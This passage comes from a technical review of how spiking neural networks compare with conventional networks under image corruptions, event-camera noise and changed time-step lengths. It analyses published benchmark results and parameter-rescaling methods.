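Clipping is more likely than rounding to be the main cause of that first loss. Going from 256 levels to 16 makes the rounding steps 17 times coarser, but the 18-layer network loses only another 2.2 points on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues set each layer's range from quantiles of its activations and clip anything above it. Spiking neurons also have a ceiling, because a binary neuron cannot send more than one spike per step.

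Low precision seems to matter more in the deepest network. Going from 34 to 50 layers hardly changes the full-precision network's retention, but it lowers the 4-bit network's from 0.46 to 0.43 and the MPSN network's from 0.48 to 0.43. Small errors that build up from layer to layer would explain both declines.

The rounded networks are also the more realistic comparison for small devices, which often run conventional networks at 8 bits to save energy. On corrupted images, the MPSN network is about one point behind the rounded network when both have 18 or 34 layers, but 5 points behind when both have 50.

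### Fog, contrast and brightness

Averages over many corruptions hide large differences between corruption types. Luo and colleagues report results for each type for two SNNs on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, before any adaptation. One is a VGG9, a plain convolutional network, with 25 time steps and separate batch normalisation parameters for each step. The other is an 11-layer ResNet with 30 time steps and no batch normalisation. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) gives a similar breakdown for a direct-coded VGG11, but averages over all five severities, so its figures are higher.

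| Corruption | VGG9, severity 5 (%) | ResNet11, severity 5 (%) | Direct-coded VGG11, all severities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 90.6 | 91.0 | 93.7 |
| JPEG compression | 84.3 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
| Brightness | 82.4 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| Snow | 76.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| Defocus blur | 63.1 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Impulse noise | 58.6 | 49.6 | 70.5 |
| Fog | 43.6 | 42.8 | 80.9 |
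| Contrast | 22.5 | 12.7 | 67.5 |
| Average of 15 types | 66.6 | 66.0 | 81.2 |

Of the two corruptions especially relevant to lighting, extra brightness lowers the VGG9's accuracy by about 8 points and low contrast lowers it by 68. Low contrast also leaves the ResNet11 close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Fog, which also reduces differences between pixels, roughly halves the accuracy of both networks.

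The brightness corruption adds light to the whole picture and mostly preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a filter that responds to edges can ignore it. Brightening should also have a smaller effect than dimming, according to the neuron equations. At dusk, a camera with a fixed exposure would instead scale all pixel values down, shrinking the differences between them as the contrast corruption does. The good results for brightness are therefore weak evidence that these SNNs would work well in poor light, and the contrast results are a reason to expect that they would not.

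Neither breakdown includes a conventional network. Zhang and colleagues tested one at severity 5, but their main tables give only its average over the 19 corruption types, 73.9 per cent, and the standard deviation across types, 15.8 points. Luo and colleagues' VGG9 has a similar standard deviation of 15 points across 15 types. The conventional network must therefore also have done far worse on some corruptions than on others, but the average and standard deviation do not show which.

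Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) also propose a way to adapt SNNs after deployment, in *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks*, but they are more cautious than Luo and colleagues about why SNNs degrade under shift. They write that SNNs do so "like any neural network".

Luo and colleagues also tested a spiking transformer on shifts not produced by image-processing formulas. The network classified 79.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet validation pictures correctly. It scored 67.6 per cent on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 41.9 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and cartoons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because classifiers often get them wrong, it scored 15.1 per cent. These tests again included no conventional network for comparison.

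### The 2022 localisation study

Barchid and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of SNNs before these classification results. They compared an 18-layer SEW ResNet with a conventional ResNet of the same depth on drawing a box around a cat or dog in greyscale pictures, using eight time steps and five corruptions. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each network lost, averaged over the five severities, so lower is better.

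| Network | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | JPEG | Defocus blur | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.30 | 4.05 | 4.61 |
| SNN, direct coding | 6.34 | 6.62 | 0.22 | 3.10 | 6.08 |
| SNN, Poisson coding | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 3.39 |
| SNN, time-to-first-spike | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 23.57 |
| SNN, phase coding | 5.51 | 9.06 | 0.79 | 2.13 | 7.39 |
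| SNN, saccade coding | 23.41 | 21.83 | 0.87 | 6.24 | 4.52 |

Phase coding sends the eight bits of each pixel value one after another. Saccade coding shifts the image, as small eye movements would, and sends a spike wherever a pixel changes by more than a threshold.

The Poisson-coded SNN loses less than the conventional network under every corruption. The direct-coded SNN loses less under JPEG compression and blur but more under both kinds of noise and under frost. Barchid and colleagues concluded that Poisson coding is the best compromise for handling many kinds of corruption.

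The conventional network nevertheless predicts better bounding boxes under all five corruptions. Its score falls from 80.1 on clean images to about 76.6 under Gaussian noise. The Poisson-coded SNN scores at most 76.4 on clean images, with any number of time steps, which implies at most 75.7 under the same noise. The same calculation puts the conventional network ahead for all the other corruptions and codings. The study therefore supports the claim that some SNNs lose a smaller share of their performance, but not that they perform better on corrupted images.

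Small relative losses are also easier to achieve in localisation than in classification. A classifier that can no longer recognise the image falls towards chance, while a localiser that always draws its box in the middle still overlaps with many cats and dogs. This especially helps networks with a low clean score. Time-to-first-spike coding, which has the lowest clean score, barely changes under noise or blur.

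Barchid and colleagues suggest that the spiking network loses so much accuracy under frost because it relies on the earliest spikes, and the bright ice crystals trigger spikes first. Headlights or reflections might cause the same problem, but the study did not test them.

### Coding and time steps

The input code explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Zhang and colleagues tested only direct coding, while SNNs in the localisation study had their clearest advantage with Poisson coding. Poisson coding adds noise to every training picture, so the network learns to classify pictures despite noise. With 25 time steps, the firing rate of a pixel of brightness 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.08. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the total noise in that pixel to about 0.13. A direct-coded network trained on clean pictures has had no such exposure to noise before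 the camera noise is added.

The same randomness should make low contrast harder. If the difference between two pixels of brightness 0.8 and 0.2 shrinks to 15 per cent of its original size, their brightnesses become 0.545 and 0.455. Over 25 steps, the average difference between their firing rates falls from 5.3 times to 0.6 times the random variation in that difference, so the darker pixel often fires more than the brighter one. Direct coding would pass on the smaller difference exactly. A network can recover some of the lost information by combining many pixels, but its input still contains less information.

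The results of Luo and colleagues partly fit this account. They do not state the input code of their VGG networks, but *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* describes the original model with this type of normalisation as Poisson-coded. Their VGG11 is much more robust to noise than a direct-coded network in the 2023 paper. On CIFAR-100, the VGG11 scores 42.5 per cent under Gaussian noise at severity 5, while the direct-coded network averages only 20.7 per cent over all severities, despite a higher clean accuracy of 74.1 against 69.5 per cent.

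The comparison on contrast corruption is inconclusive because the VGG11's score of 5.4 per cent is for severity 5, while the direct-coded network's 48.2 per cent is an average over all severities. The direct-coded network could have that average and still score very low at severity 5. The two networks also differ in architecture and training, so the input code is only one possible reason for their different results.

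The number of time steps, T, affects each code differently. Under Poisson coding, fewer steps make the training pictures noisier. The standard deviation for the 0.8 pixel, for example, rises from 0.08 at T = 25 to 0.14 at T = 8. Under direct coding, more steps allow finer spike counts but cannot average out noise in a still picture. The studies used 4 to 30 steps, and none varied T on corrupted pictures. Barchid and colleagues varied it on clean pictures and found no strong relation between T and performance. The value of T for the central comparison is slightly uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give four steps for their corruption tests but list the same clean LIF accuracy elsewhere for a network with six.

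### Normalisation and training

Batch normalisation may make the contrast problem worse for SNNs. Zhao and colleagues attribute losses under shift to a mismatch between the stored training statistics and the new data. Suppose the stored statistics scale a layer's clean inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a spiking neuron fires when its input stays above 1. If the inputs follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of neurons fire on clean pictures. If low contrast shrinks all inputs to 15 per cent of their size, a neuron fires only if its original input was above 6.7, so practically none do. A conventional rectified unit has a threshold of 0, so about half of these units stay active and pass on the same pattern at a smaller scale.

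This example gives a plausible reason why spiking networks would be especially sensitive to low contrast, but the effect can be weaker in real networks because training can lower the effective thresholds through learned biases. Those biases can also distort the weakened signal in a conventional network. Stored batch normalisation statistics cannot fully explain the sensitivity either, because the ResNet11 has no batch normalisation and does even worse than the VGG9 under low contrast. Testing matched spiking and conventional networks at each contrast level would show whether spiking causes the sensitivity.

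Training data can matter more than the type of neuron. In the 2023 paper, a direct-coded VGG11 trained on deliberately disturbed images scored 86.3 per cent under Gaussian noise, compared with 72.3 per cent for the ordinary version. It did worse than the ordinary version under fog (74.9 against 80.9 per cent) and contrast (65.3 against 67.5 per cent). The 14-point gain under noise and the 6-point loss under fog are both several times larger than the 1.8-point gap between the LIF and conventional networks.

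Differences in augmentation (random changes made to training pictures) make it risky to compare an SNN from one paper with a conventional network from another. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues flipped pictures, erased parts of them and blended pairs together. Zhao and colleagues flipped, cropped and masked theirs, and for one network also used AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of each picture. The ordinary VGG11 in the 2023 paper retains 87 per cent of its clean accuracy, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' LIF network, but the two figures come from different architectures, augmentations and sets of corruptions.

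The matched tests support only the fairly narrow claim that direct-coded SNNs tend to lose somewhat more accuracy on corrupted images than full-precision conventional networks. The difference is about one point on CIFAR-10-C and about three on ImageNet-C, after accounting for clean accuracy. Conventional networks with low-precision activations show much of the same weakness. The favourable results for Poisson coding are compatible with this, since they concern a different input code and come with lower clean accuracy.

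### Limits of corrupted still images

Tests on corrupted photographs don't show how an SNN's memory of earlier images affects its robustness, because the membrane potentials normally start from zero for each image. On a moving robot, the potentials carry over from one view to the next. This could help average out changing noise, but it could also let a brief corruption affect later decisions. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C measure neither effect. They also apply one corruption at a time, while a camera at dusk may produce noise, blur and low contrast together.

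Robustness rankings from still-image classification may not hold for tasks such as navigation. SpikingNav's encoder was less robust than a conventional one when used to classify images, but the complete spiking navigator kept more of its performance on corrupted camera images than its conventional counterpart.

The ranking can also change in the other direction. Barchid and colleagues repeated their localisation test with event-camera recordings, made by moving the camera in front of pictures on a screen. On clean recordings, the SNN did better than the conventional network when the recording was divided into ten or fewer time steps. When they added hot pixels, which are broken pixels that fire constantly, the SNN lost 17.8 per cent of its score and the conventional network lost 4.9 per cent. With extra random background events, the losses were 8.9 and 6.1 per cent. They attribute the SNN's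 sensitivity to hot pixels to its membrane potentials, which accumulate the false events across time steps and make neurons fire too often.

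## Event-stream tests with lost, delayed and spurious events

Barchid and colleagues added hot pixels and background events to their recordings, both of which are extra events. An event camera can also lose events, report them late or assign them to the wrong pixel. DVS Gesture-C, a corrupted version of a standard gesture dataset, includes all of these faults. Luo and colleagues tested a spiking network on it, and the network performed well with extra events but badly when events were missing or had the wrong timestamps.

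### The DVS Gesture-C test

The original dataset, DVS Gesture, contains event-camera recordings of hand and arm movements. According to *Axonal Delay As a Short-Term Memory* (2022), 29 people performed 11 gestures under three lighting conditions, and the training set covers the first 23 people and the test set covers the last six. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) gives the sensor size as 128 × 128 pixels. Ten of the classes are set movements, such as clapping and playing air guitar, and the eleventh contains gestures the participants invented.

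*Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DVS Gesture-C, a set of test recordings with six kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, made with the event-data software library Tonic. Luo and colleagues used only the highest level. Their spiking ConvLSTM, a convolutional network with gated memory cells that carry information from one time step to the next, classified 93.36 per cent of clean recordings correctly, compared with about 9 per cent for guessing. The table shows its results before any adaptation.

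| Corruption | Change to the recording | Possible physical cause | Accuracy (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time jitter | every timestamp shifts by a random amount | varying delays in pixels or readout | 31.06 | 0.33 |
| Refractory period | each pixel stays silent for a while after an event | slow pixel reset | 36.74 | 0.39 |
| Dropped pixels | some pixels report nothing | dead pixels | 53.03 | 0.57 |
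| Dropped events | random events disappear | overloaded readout | 54.55 | 0.58 |
| Uniform noise | extra events appear at random pixels and times | electronic noise in the pixels | 91.67 | 0.98 |
| Spatial jitter | events move to nearby pixels | errors in pixel addresses | 92.05 | 0.99 |

Luo and colleagues do not give the corruption strengths in physical units, such as milliseconds of jitter or the share of events lost. The ranking depends partly on how strong Huang and colleagues made each corruption. If the highest severity removes most of the real events but adds only a little noise, almost any classifier would produce a similar ranking.

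All six scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 264 recordings, from 82 for time jitter to 243 for spatial jitter. Most of the DVS Gesture scores in *Spike-TBR* (Magrini, Becattini and colleagues, 2025) also fit a test set of 264. Luo and colleagues' clean score instead equals 239 out of 256, perhaps because their software left out an incomplete final batch of eight recordings. If so, the network would have got between 239 and 247 right on all 264. Its results under uniform noise (242) and spatial jitter (243) fall within that range, so these two corruptions may have caused no loss.

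With 264 recordings, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the four low scores and 1.7 points for the two high ones. The scores for dropped pixels and dropped events differ by four recordings, which could easily be due to chance. The 37-point gap between dropped events and uniform noise is more than ten standard errors. However, the recordings come from only six people, about 44 from each, so the scores are a less certain guide to how the network would do with new people.

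### Why missing events can hurt more than surplus ones

Losing events weakens the input to the first layer, much as dimming does for a still image. If half the events disappear, the input to the LIF neuron from the earlier examples falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per step, and the neuron goes from one spike in four steps to none. A single spurious event of weight 0.5 raises the potential halfway to the threshold, and the added potential then leaks away.

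When events are sparse, a neuron that needs two events close together fires at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the event rate. Dropping half of the events then removes about three quarters of its spikes, while noise at a tenth of the signal's event rate produces only about a hundredth as many spikes as the signal. The threshold that protects the neuron from scattered noise therefore also makes it vulnerable to missing events. A conventional unit with a negative bias has the same trade-off, since it also needs several events before it responds.

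A longer refractory period mainly removes events from the busiest pixels. If a pixel sends events at random with an average rate λ, a refractory period r lowers that rate to λ/(1 + λr). A period of 10 milliseconds reduces 100 events per second to 50, but 10 events per second only to 9.1. At these rates, the moving arm would lose half of its events and a quiet background about a tenth, which would reduce the contrast between them. Random dropping preserves that contrast on average. This may be why the refractory period did more damage than dropped events, although a more severe setting of the refractory period could also explain the difference.

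Time jitter can break up a burst even though it removes no events. The example neuron fires if events of weight 0.5 arrive in three successive steps, but it never fires if they arrive seven or more steps apart, because too much of the potential leaks away between them.

Binning limits this effect, because jitter changes the network's input only when it moves an event into another time slice. If the jitter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, it moves about 63 per cent of events into another slice when slices are 1 millisecond wide, as in the SpiNNaker2 study, but only 0.8 per cent when they are 100 milliseconds wide. An accuracy of 31 per cent therefore suggests that the jitter was large compared with the network's time steps.

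Jitter that large also destroys information that any classifier would need. For example, DVS Gesture includes clockwise and anticlockwise arm circles, which differ mainly in the order of the arm's positions. A conventional network that sums a whole recording into one image would get the same input with or without jitter, but it would already have discarded that order. Luo and colleagues did not test a conventional ConvLSTM, so their result does not show that spiking caused the failure.

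### Dendritic and noisy neurons

Huang and colleagues created DVS Gesture-C to test neurons with several input branches modelled on biological dendrites. Each branch has its own leaky potential and passes it through a nonlinear function to the main body of the neuron. The accuracy of five of their six branched networks fell much less from its clean level than an ordinary SNN's did. In one of the five, the drop was on average about half the ordinary SNN's (a ratio of 0.502).

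The same network nevertheless made about 6 per cent more errors on the damaged recordings than the ordinary SNN, so it is not an improvement for a user who needs correct answers on such recordings. Its accuracy on clean recordings was probably lower to begin with, which left less room for it to fall. All the networks in this comparison are spiking.

Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, had earlier added random noise to the membrane potentials, so that a neuron near its threshold fires with some probability instead of always or never. They tested these noisy networks on DVS-CIFAR, a set of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures. When they randomly dropped events, the noisy networks were more accurate than ordinary SNNs in most cases.

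Ma and colleagues also disturbed the spikes inside the networks. At a disturbance level of 0.01, a noisy 19-layer network was 4.5 per cent more accurate than the ordinary version. At 0.04, the difference grew to 46.3 per cent. The ordinary network evidently deteriorated much faster, which fits the earlier calculation that flipped spikes cause more flips in later layers. But disturbed spikes are closer to unreliable hardware than to a change in the input, and a conventional network has no direct equivalent.

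The benefit of noisy neurons also depends on the test. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C comparison, the noisy design had lower retention than the plain LIF network.

### A spiking filter in front of a conventional network

Magrini and colleagues used the threshold and leak only as a noise filter. They started from temporal binary representation (TBR), an existing way of turning events into images. TBR divides a time window into slices and records for each pixel whether any event occurred in each slice. It then treats the ones and zeros as a binary number, with the newest slice as the most significant digit. With eight slices, a single noise event in the newest slice changes the pixel by 128/255, or about half its range.

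Spike-TBR places one spiking neuron at each pixel and records its spikes instead of the raw events. In the basic LIF version, each event adds 1 to the potential and the threshold is 1.1, so a single event cannot trigger a spike. A second event triggers one only if at least 0.1 of the potential from the first remains. With β = 0.5, the second event must arrive within three steps, and with β = 0.9, within 21.

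Suppose each pixel has a 1 per cent chance of a noise event in each step. The chance that such an event follows another at the same pixel closely enough to pass through is 3 per cent with β = 0.5 and 19 per cent with β = 0.9. As a rough prediction, the faster leak (β = 0.5) should therefore remove about 97 per cent of the noise, and the slower one (β = 0.9) about 81 per cent.

The results on DVS Gesture are in the predicted direction. With 1 per cent noise, the conventional classifier scored 93.9 per cent using the filter with β = 0.5, 79.2 per cent using the filter with β = 0.9, and 40.5 per cent using plain TBR. The filter and plain TBR both reach 99.6 per cent on clean recordings. With 5 per cent noise, the classifier performed at chance even using the filter with β = 0.5.

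On DVSLip, a set of recordings of people speaking words, the faster leak (β = 0.5) was less accurate than the slower one (β = 0.9). It scored 65.7 against 75.9 per cent without noise, and 6.6 against 27.1 per cent with 1 per cent noise. Magrini and colleagues explain that lip movements produce far fewer events, so a neuron with a fast leak discards much of the signal. The results show the trade-off between rejecting noise and losing real events. A leak suited to one event rate may therefore be unsuitable when people move more slowly or the camera reports fewer changes.

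Magrini and colleagues also trained the conventional classifier on noisy TBR images. When trained with 1 per cent noise, it reached 99.2 per cent accuracy at that noise level, better than the spiking filter, but fell to 9.5 per cent, close to chance, at 2 per cent noise. A classifier trained with 0.1 per cent noise reached 11.7 per cent accuracy at 1 per cent noise, compared with 40.5 per cent for the one trained without noise.

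The Spike-TBR paper also tests the filter on real noise, by recording a static scene with an event camera and adding those events to the gesture recordings. With 25 milliseconds' worth of noise added to each slice, Spike-TBR scored 84.5 per cent and plain TBR was at chance. The two methods may not have had equal training. The caption describes Spike-TBR as trained on synthetic noise, but the conclusion leaves training with noise for future work.

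These tests provide little evidence about the robustness of a complete SNN, because the network that recognises the gestures is conventional. They show that a leaky counter with a threshold removes isolated events with little computation. The spiking layer needs about 50,000 additions, compared with 194 million multiply-and-add operations for the rest of the system. Magrini and colleagues did not compare the spiking layer with an ordinary event filter, which could also remove isolated events before the conversion to TBR.

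### Shot noise in spiking and conventional networks

*Learning from Noise* (Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak, 2025) compares spiking and conventional networks on data with added shot noise. These spurious events occur when random fluctuations in a pixel's circuits cross its event threshold, and their number varies with brightness, temperature and camera settings. The simulation uses the same average noise rate for every pixel, set between 0.01 and 5 events per second.

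The tests used N-Caltech101, Mini N-ImageNet and N-Cars. The first two contain event-camera recordings of pictures on a screen, in 101 and 100 categories respectively. N-Cars contains recordings of real streets with and without a car. N-Caltech101 inputs have 43,200 pixels and cover 50 milliseconds, so one noise event per pixel per second adds about 2,160 events to each input.

The spiking and conventional networks are both 18-layer ResNets with 11.17 million parameters. The spiking one receives the events in ten time slices, while the conventional one receives a single image of the event counts over the whole window. Kowalczyk and colleagues trained one version of each on the original recordings and another on recordings with the noise filtered out. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in per cent at 0.01, 1 and 5 noise events per pixel per second.

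| Dataset and training recordings | Conventional ResNet | Spiking ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| N-Caltech101, original | 67.2 / 54.1 / 35.4 | 58.4 / 45.1 / 31.6 |
| N-Caltech101, filtered | 68.8 / 50.2 / 38.0 | 63.2 / 37.4 / 14.5 |
| N-Cars, original | 77.9 / 62.3 / 49.3 | 89.2 / 82.3 / 48.9 |
| N-Cars, filtered | 88.6 / 58.7 / 52.0 | 89.3 / 54.4 / 49.1 |
| Mini N-ImageNet, original | 42.9 / 38.2 / 20.1 | 36.4 / 34.8 / 21.1 |
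| Mini N-ImageNet, filtered | 45.8 / 38.0 / 20.0 | 42.5 / 38.5 / 15.6 |

When trained on the original recordings, the spiking network is not especially sensitive to noise compared with the conventional one. On N-Caltech101, both networks keep slightly more than half of their accuracy as noise rises from the lowest to the highest level. On Mini N-ImageNet, the spiking network keeps 58 per cent of its accuracy and the conventional one 47 per cent. On N-Cars, the accuracy of both falls to about 50 per cent, which is chance with two classes.

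After training on filtered recordings, the spiking network keeps 23 per cent of its accuracy under heavy noise on N-Caltech101, while the conventional network keeps 55 per cent. On Mini N-ImageNet, the figures are 37 and 44 per cent. The original recordings contain some of the camera's own noise, so training on them may have made the spiking network more robust to it. Filtering is common. The SpiNNaker2 study, for example, removed isolated events to improve accuracy on DVS Gesture.

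The spiking ResNet uses integrate-and-fire neurons without a leak, so noise events can add up over the ten time slices, much like the hot-pixel events in the study by Barchid and colleagues. The experiments do not test whether a leak would filter out the noise.

Architecture affected robustness more than spiking did in some of these tests. When trained on the original N-Caltech101 recordings, a conventional vision transformer kept 88 per cent of its accuracy as noise rose from the lowest level to the highest, while a conventional graph network kept only 29 per cent. Whether an SNN looks more robust could therefore depend on which conventional network it is compared with.

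Some of the N-Cars results are erratic. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.05 events per pixel per second adds only about 48 events to an input, yet the conventional network trained on the original recordings drops from 77.9 to 56.5 per cent. The spiking network falls to 69.1 per cent at a noise rate of 0.25 but recovers to 82.3 per cent at a rate of 1. Kowalczyk and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these figures, so small differences between the networks may be due to chance.

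### Training with varied noise

Kowalczyk and colleagues then added a random amount of noise, sometimes none, to each training recording. On N-Caltech101, the spiking network's accuracy, averaged over all noise levels, rose from 46.5 per cent with the original training to 65.8 per cent, and the conventional network's rose from 52.1 to 69.5 per cent. On N-Cars, the spiking network's accuracy rose from 69.4 to 89.4 per cent and the conventional network's from 58.6 to 91.7 per cent.

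After this training, the accuracy of both ResNets hardly changed with the noise level. Its standard deviation across noise levels was below one point on all three datasets. The spiking network remained 2 to 5 points less accurate on average, but this gap does not indicate greater sensitivity to noise, because its accuracy was almost constant.

Varying the noise rate during training was important. When every training recording had a noise rate of 1, the spiking network's accuracy on N-Caltech101 fell from 64.3 per cent at that rate to 22.3 per cent at a rate of 5, and the conventional network's fell from 69.9 to 45.2 per cent. Magrini and colleagues' classifier also failed when the noise exceeded its training level, so their spiking filter still needs to be compared with training on varied noise.

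Both ResNets again did best after training with varied synthetic noise when tested on real noise, which Kowalczyk and colleagues recorded from a static scene at different event thresholds. This training did little harm on noise-free recordings, where the spiking network gained about 2 per cent on N-Caltech101 and lost about 1 per cent on N-Cars and 2 per cent on Mini N-ImageNet, compared with training on filtered recordings.

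Filtering the test recordings was less effective than training with varied noise. A filter that deletes events without close neighbours raised the average accuracy of the spiking network trained on filtered N-Caltech101 recordings from 38.6 to 52.6 per cent. The same filter lowered the average accuracy of the network trained with varied noise from 65.8 to 65.1 per cent, probably because it also deleted real events.

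These experiments only add events, but the spiking ConvLSTM had its worst results with missing and mistimed events. None of the studies tested a spiking and a conventional network on the same recordings with dropped events, longer refractory periods or time jitter. A useful test would run both kinds of ConvLSTM on DVS Gesture-C, measure the strength of each corruption in physical units, and remove as many events in one condition as it adds in another. It would also need spiking networks with and without a leak, to separate the effect of the leak from that of the binary spikes.

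## Tests with a changed sampling rate or number of time steps

The corruptions in DVS Gesture-C delete, add or move individual events. Distribution shift can also occur when the recording is intact but the length of the network's time step changes, because the sensor samples at a different rate or the software sorts the events into wider bins. The task is the same and most of the information remains, but the accuracy of an unadjusted SNN can fall by more than half.

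### Why trained parameters depend on the step length

A LIF neuron's leak factor, α = exp(−Δ/τ), depends on the step length Δ and the time constant τ. A trained network usually stores α rather than τ, so changing the step length changes the time constant. If a network trained with 1-millisecond steps and α = 0.95 then runs with 2-millisecond steps, its time constant doubles from 19.5 to 39 milliseconds. To keep the original time constant, α would have to be 0.95², or 0.9025.

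Wider bins also contain more events. If the software adds up the events in each bin, doubling the width doubles the average input per step. If a neuron's potential is a running average of its input, an input that used to hold the potential at 0.8 times the threshold never caused a spike. The doubled input drives the potential towards 1.6 times the threshold, so the neuron fires regularly.

Recurrent connections depend on the step length too. A spike sent to another neuron in the same layer arrives one step later, so doubling the step length doubles the delay. Adjusting each neuron's leak cannot undo this change in delay.

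The step length Δ is easily confused with the number of steps T. Cutting a fixed recording into more steps makes each step shorter, whereas running for more steps of the same length covers more of the recording. With a still image, extra steps only repeat the input. In *Comparing SNNs and RNNs on Neuromorphic Vision Datasets*, He, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional SNNs on DVS Gesture with different step lengths but always 60 steps. Accuracy rose from 71.5 per cent with 1-millisecond steps to 93.4 per cent with 25-millisecond steps, but the first network received only 60 milliseconds of each gesture and the second 1.5 seconds, so the gain cannot be attributed to step length alone.

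In *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Ledinauskas, Ruseckas and colleagues (2020) changed only the number of time steps. They trained a small image classifier with 10, 20 or 40 steps and then varied the number at inference. Running for more steps than in training did not improve accuracy, though it does help converted networks, which rely on spike counts. Ledinauskas and colleagues suggest that directly trained SNNs instead learn to use the timing of spikes within the training window.

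### Spoken words in wider and narrower bins

In *Zero-shot Temporal Resolution Domain Adaptation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Karilanova, Fabre and colleagues (2024) tested a changed Δ on three datasets. The first, the Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD), contains spoken digits in German and English, which a model of the inner ear converted into spikes on 700 channels. The second contains 100 spoken keywords from five languages, and the third is N-MNIST.

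Their networks have two hidden layers of 1,024 adaptive LIF neurons. Each neuron has a second variable that grows with its activity and lowers its potential. One version is feed-forward, and the other has recurrent connections within each layer. The researchers coarsened the data by summing neighbouring time steps. They averaged every result over ten training runs.

The paper gives the SHD inputs as 100 steps of 1 millisecond, which would cover only 0.1 seconds. The recordings last 0.2 to 1.4 seconds, according to *Full Integer Arithmetic Online Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). Cramer, Stradmann and colleagues, who created the dataset, simulated one second per recording in *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks* (2019). *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) also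 uses one second, divided into 500 bins of 2 milliseconds. Each of the 100 steps would have to last about 10 milliseconds to cover one second.

The accuracy figures also suggest longer steps. When Karilanova and colleagues merged all 100 steps into one, the feed-forward network still scored 50.2 per cent, not far below the 56 to 60 per cent that Cramer and colleagues' best classifiers reached using only the spike counts of whole recordings. The apparent error does not affect the adaptation methods, which use only the ratio of the new step length to the old one. But the SHD tests probably compare steps of about 10 and 20 milliseconds, so they do not show that an SNN is sensitive to a change of one millisecond.

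A feed-forward network trained on double-width SHD bins scored 90.3 per cent on bins of that width but only 58.1 per cent on the original fine bins, compared with 91.5 per cent for a network trained on the fine bins. On the keywords, the network trained on double-width bins scored 40.5 per cent on fine bins, and the one trained on fine bins scored 92.4 per cent. Recurrent networks trained on double-width bins did even worse on fine bins, scoring 31.8 per cent on SHD and 22.2 per cent on the keywords.

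On N-MNIST, the same change lowered the accuracy of the feed-forward network by about 3 points and that of the recurrent one by about 1 point. These recordings show a still digit in front of a moving camera, so timing carries little information. A feed-forward network that received each whole recording as a single bin still classified 92.5 per cent correctly. For speech, how long the neurons' memory lasts matters much more. When Cramer and colleagues trained a recurrent SNN on SHD with all time constants four times as long, its accuracy rose from 71.4 to 79.9 per cent.

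### The correction for batch normalisation

Even for the scores without adaptation, Karilanova and colleagues rescaled the stored statistics of the first batch normalisation layer to allow for the changed input per time step. Without this rescaling, the feed-forward SHD network trained on wide bins scored only 21.2 per cent on fine bins.

Their correction doubles the mean and quadruples the variance when the bins become twice as wide. The derivation assumes that successive steps are independent, but the variance would then only double. It would quadruple if the values at the two steps were always equal. Real spike trains probably lie between these cases, so the correction is likely to make the normalised input too weak on wide bins and too strong on narrow ones.

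Karilanova and colleagues also normalised with the true statistics of the new data, which a deployed system might not have. With no other adaptation, this raised the feed-forward SHD score from 58.2 to 66.7 per cent when the time steps became shorter, and from 57.1 to 71.2 per cent when they became longer. Inaccurate normalisation therefore explains part of the loss, but more than half of it remains in both cases.

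### Rescaling one neuron

Karilanova and colleagues convert the neuron's own parameters by treating it as a linear state-space model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. They count the neuron's own spike as one of the inputs. For a plain LIF neuron, the update is

u[t+1] = A·u[t] + B·x[t] − R·s[t]

Here A = α is the leak factor, B = 1 − α is the input gain, and R = αθ is the amount that a spike subtracts. The spike s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. If ρ is the new step length divided by the old one, the methods change the parameters as follows:

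- Integral: raise A to the power ρ, and multiply B and R by (A^ρ − 1)/(A − 1), using the old A
- Euler: replace A with 1 + ρ(A − 1), and multiply B and R by ρ
- Time constant: raise A to the power ρ, and recalculate B = 1 − A and R = Aθ from the new A

The time-constant method is older and serves as the benchmark. The Integral method is exact for a linear system whose input stays constant during each step, while the Euler method is a straight-line approximation. The Expectation method gives almost the same results as Integral.

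The table shows the parameters for α = 0.95 when the step doubles from 1 to 2 milliseconds. The last two rows apply to a neuron whose input exceeds its average potential by θ, so it fires an average of B·θ/R spikes per step.

| | Original | Integral | Euler | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak factor A | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.90 | 0.9025 |
| Input gain B | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 0.0975 |
| Reset R | 0.95θ | 1.85θ | 1.90θ | 0.90θ |
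| Spikes per step | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.108 |
| Spikes per 100 ms | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The Integral and time-constant methods give the same leak and input gain, but the Integral reset is about twice as large. If the original neuron fires once, the spike subtracts 0.95θ, of which 0.90θ remains after one more step. The time-constant method uses this remainder as its reset. The Integral method uses 1.85θ, the total reduction when the original neuron fires in two successive steps. It therefore subtracts enough for two spikes, although the neuron can fire only once in the longer step.

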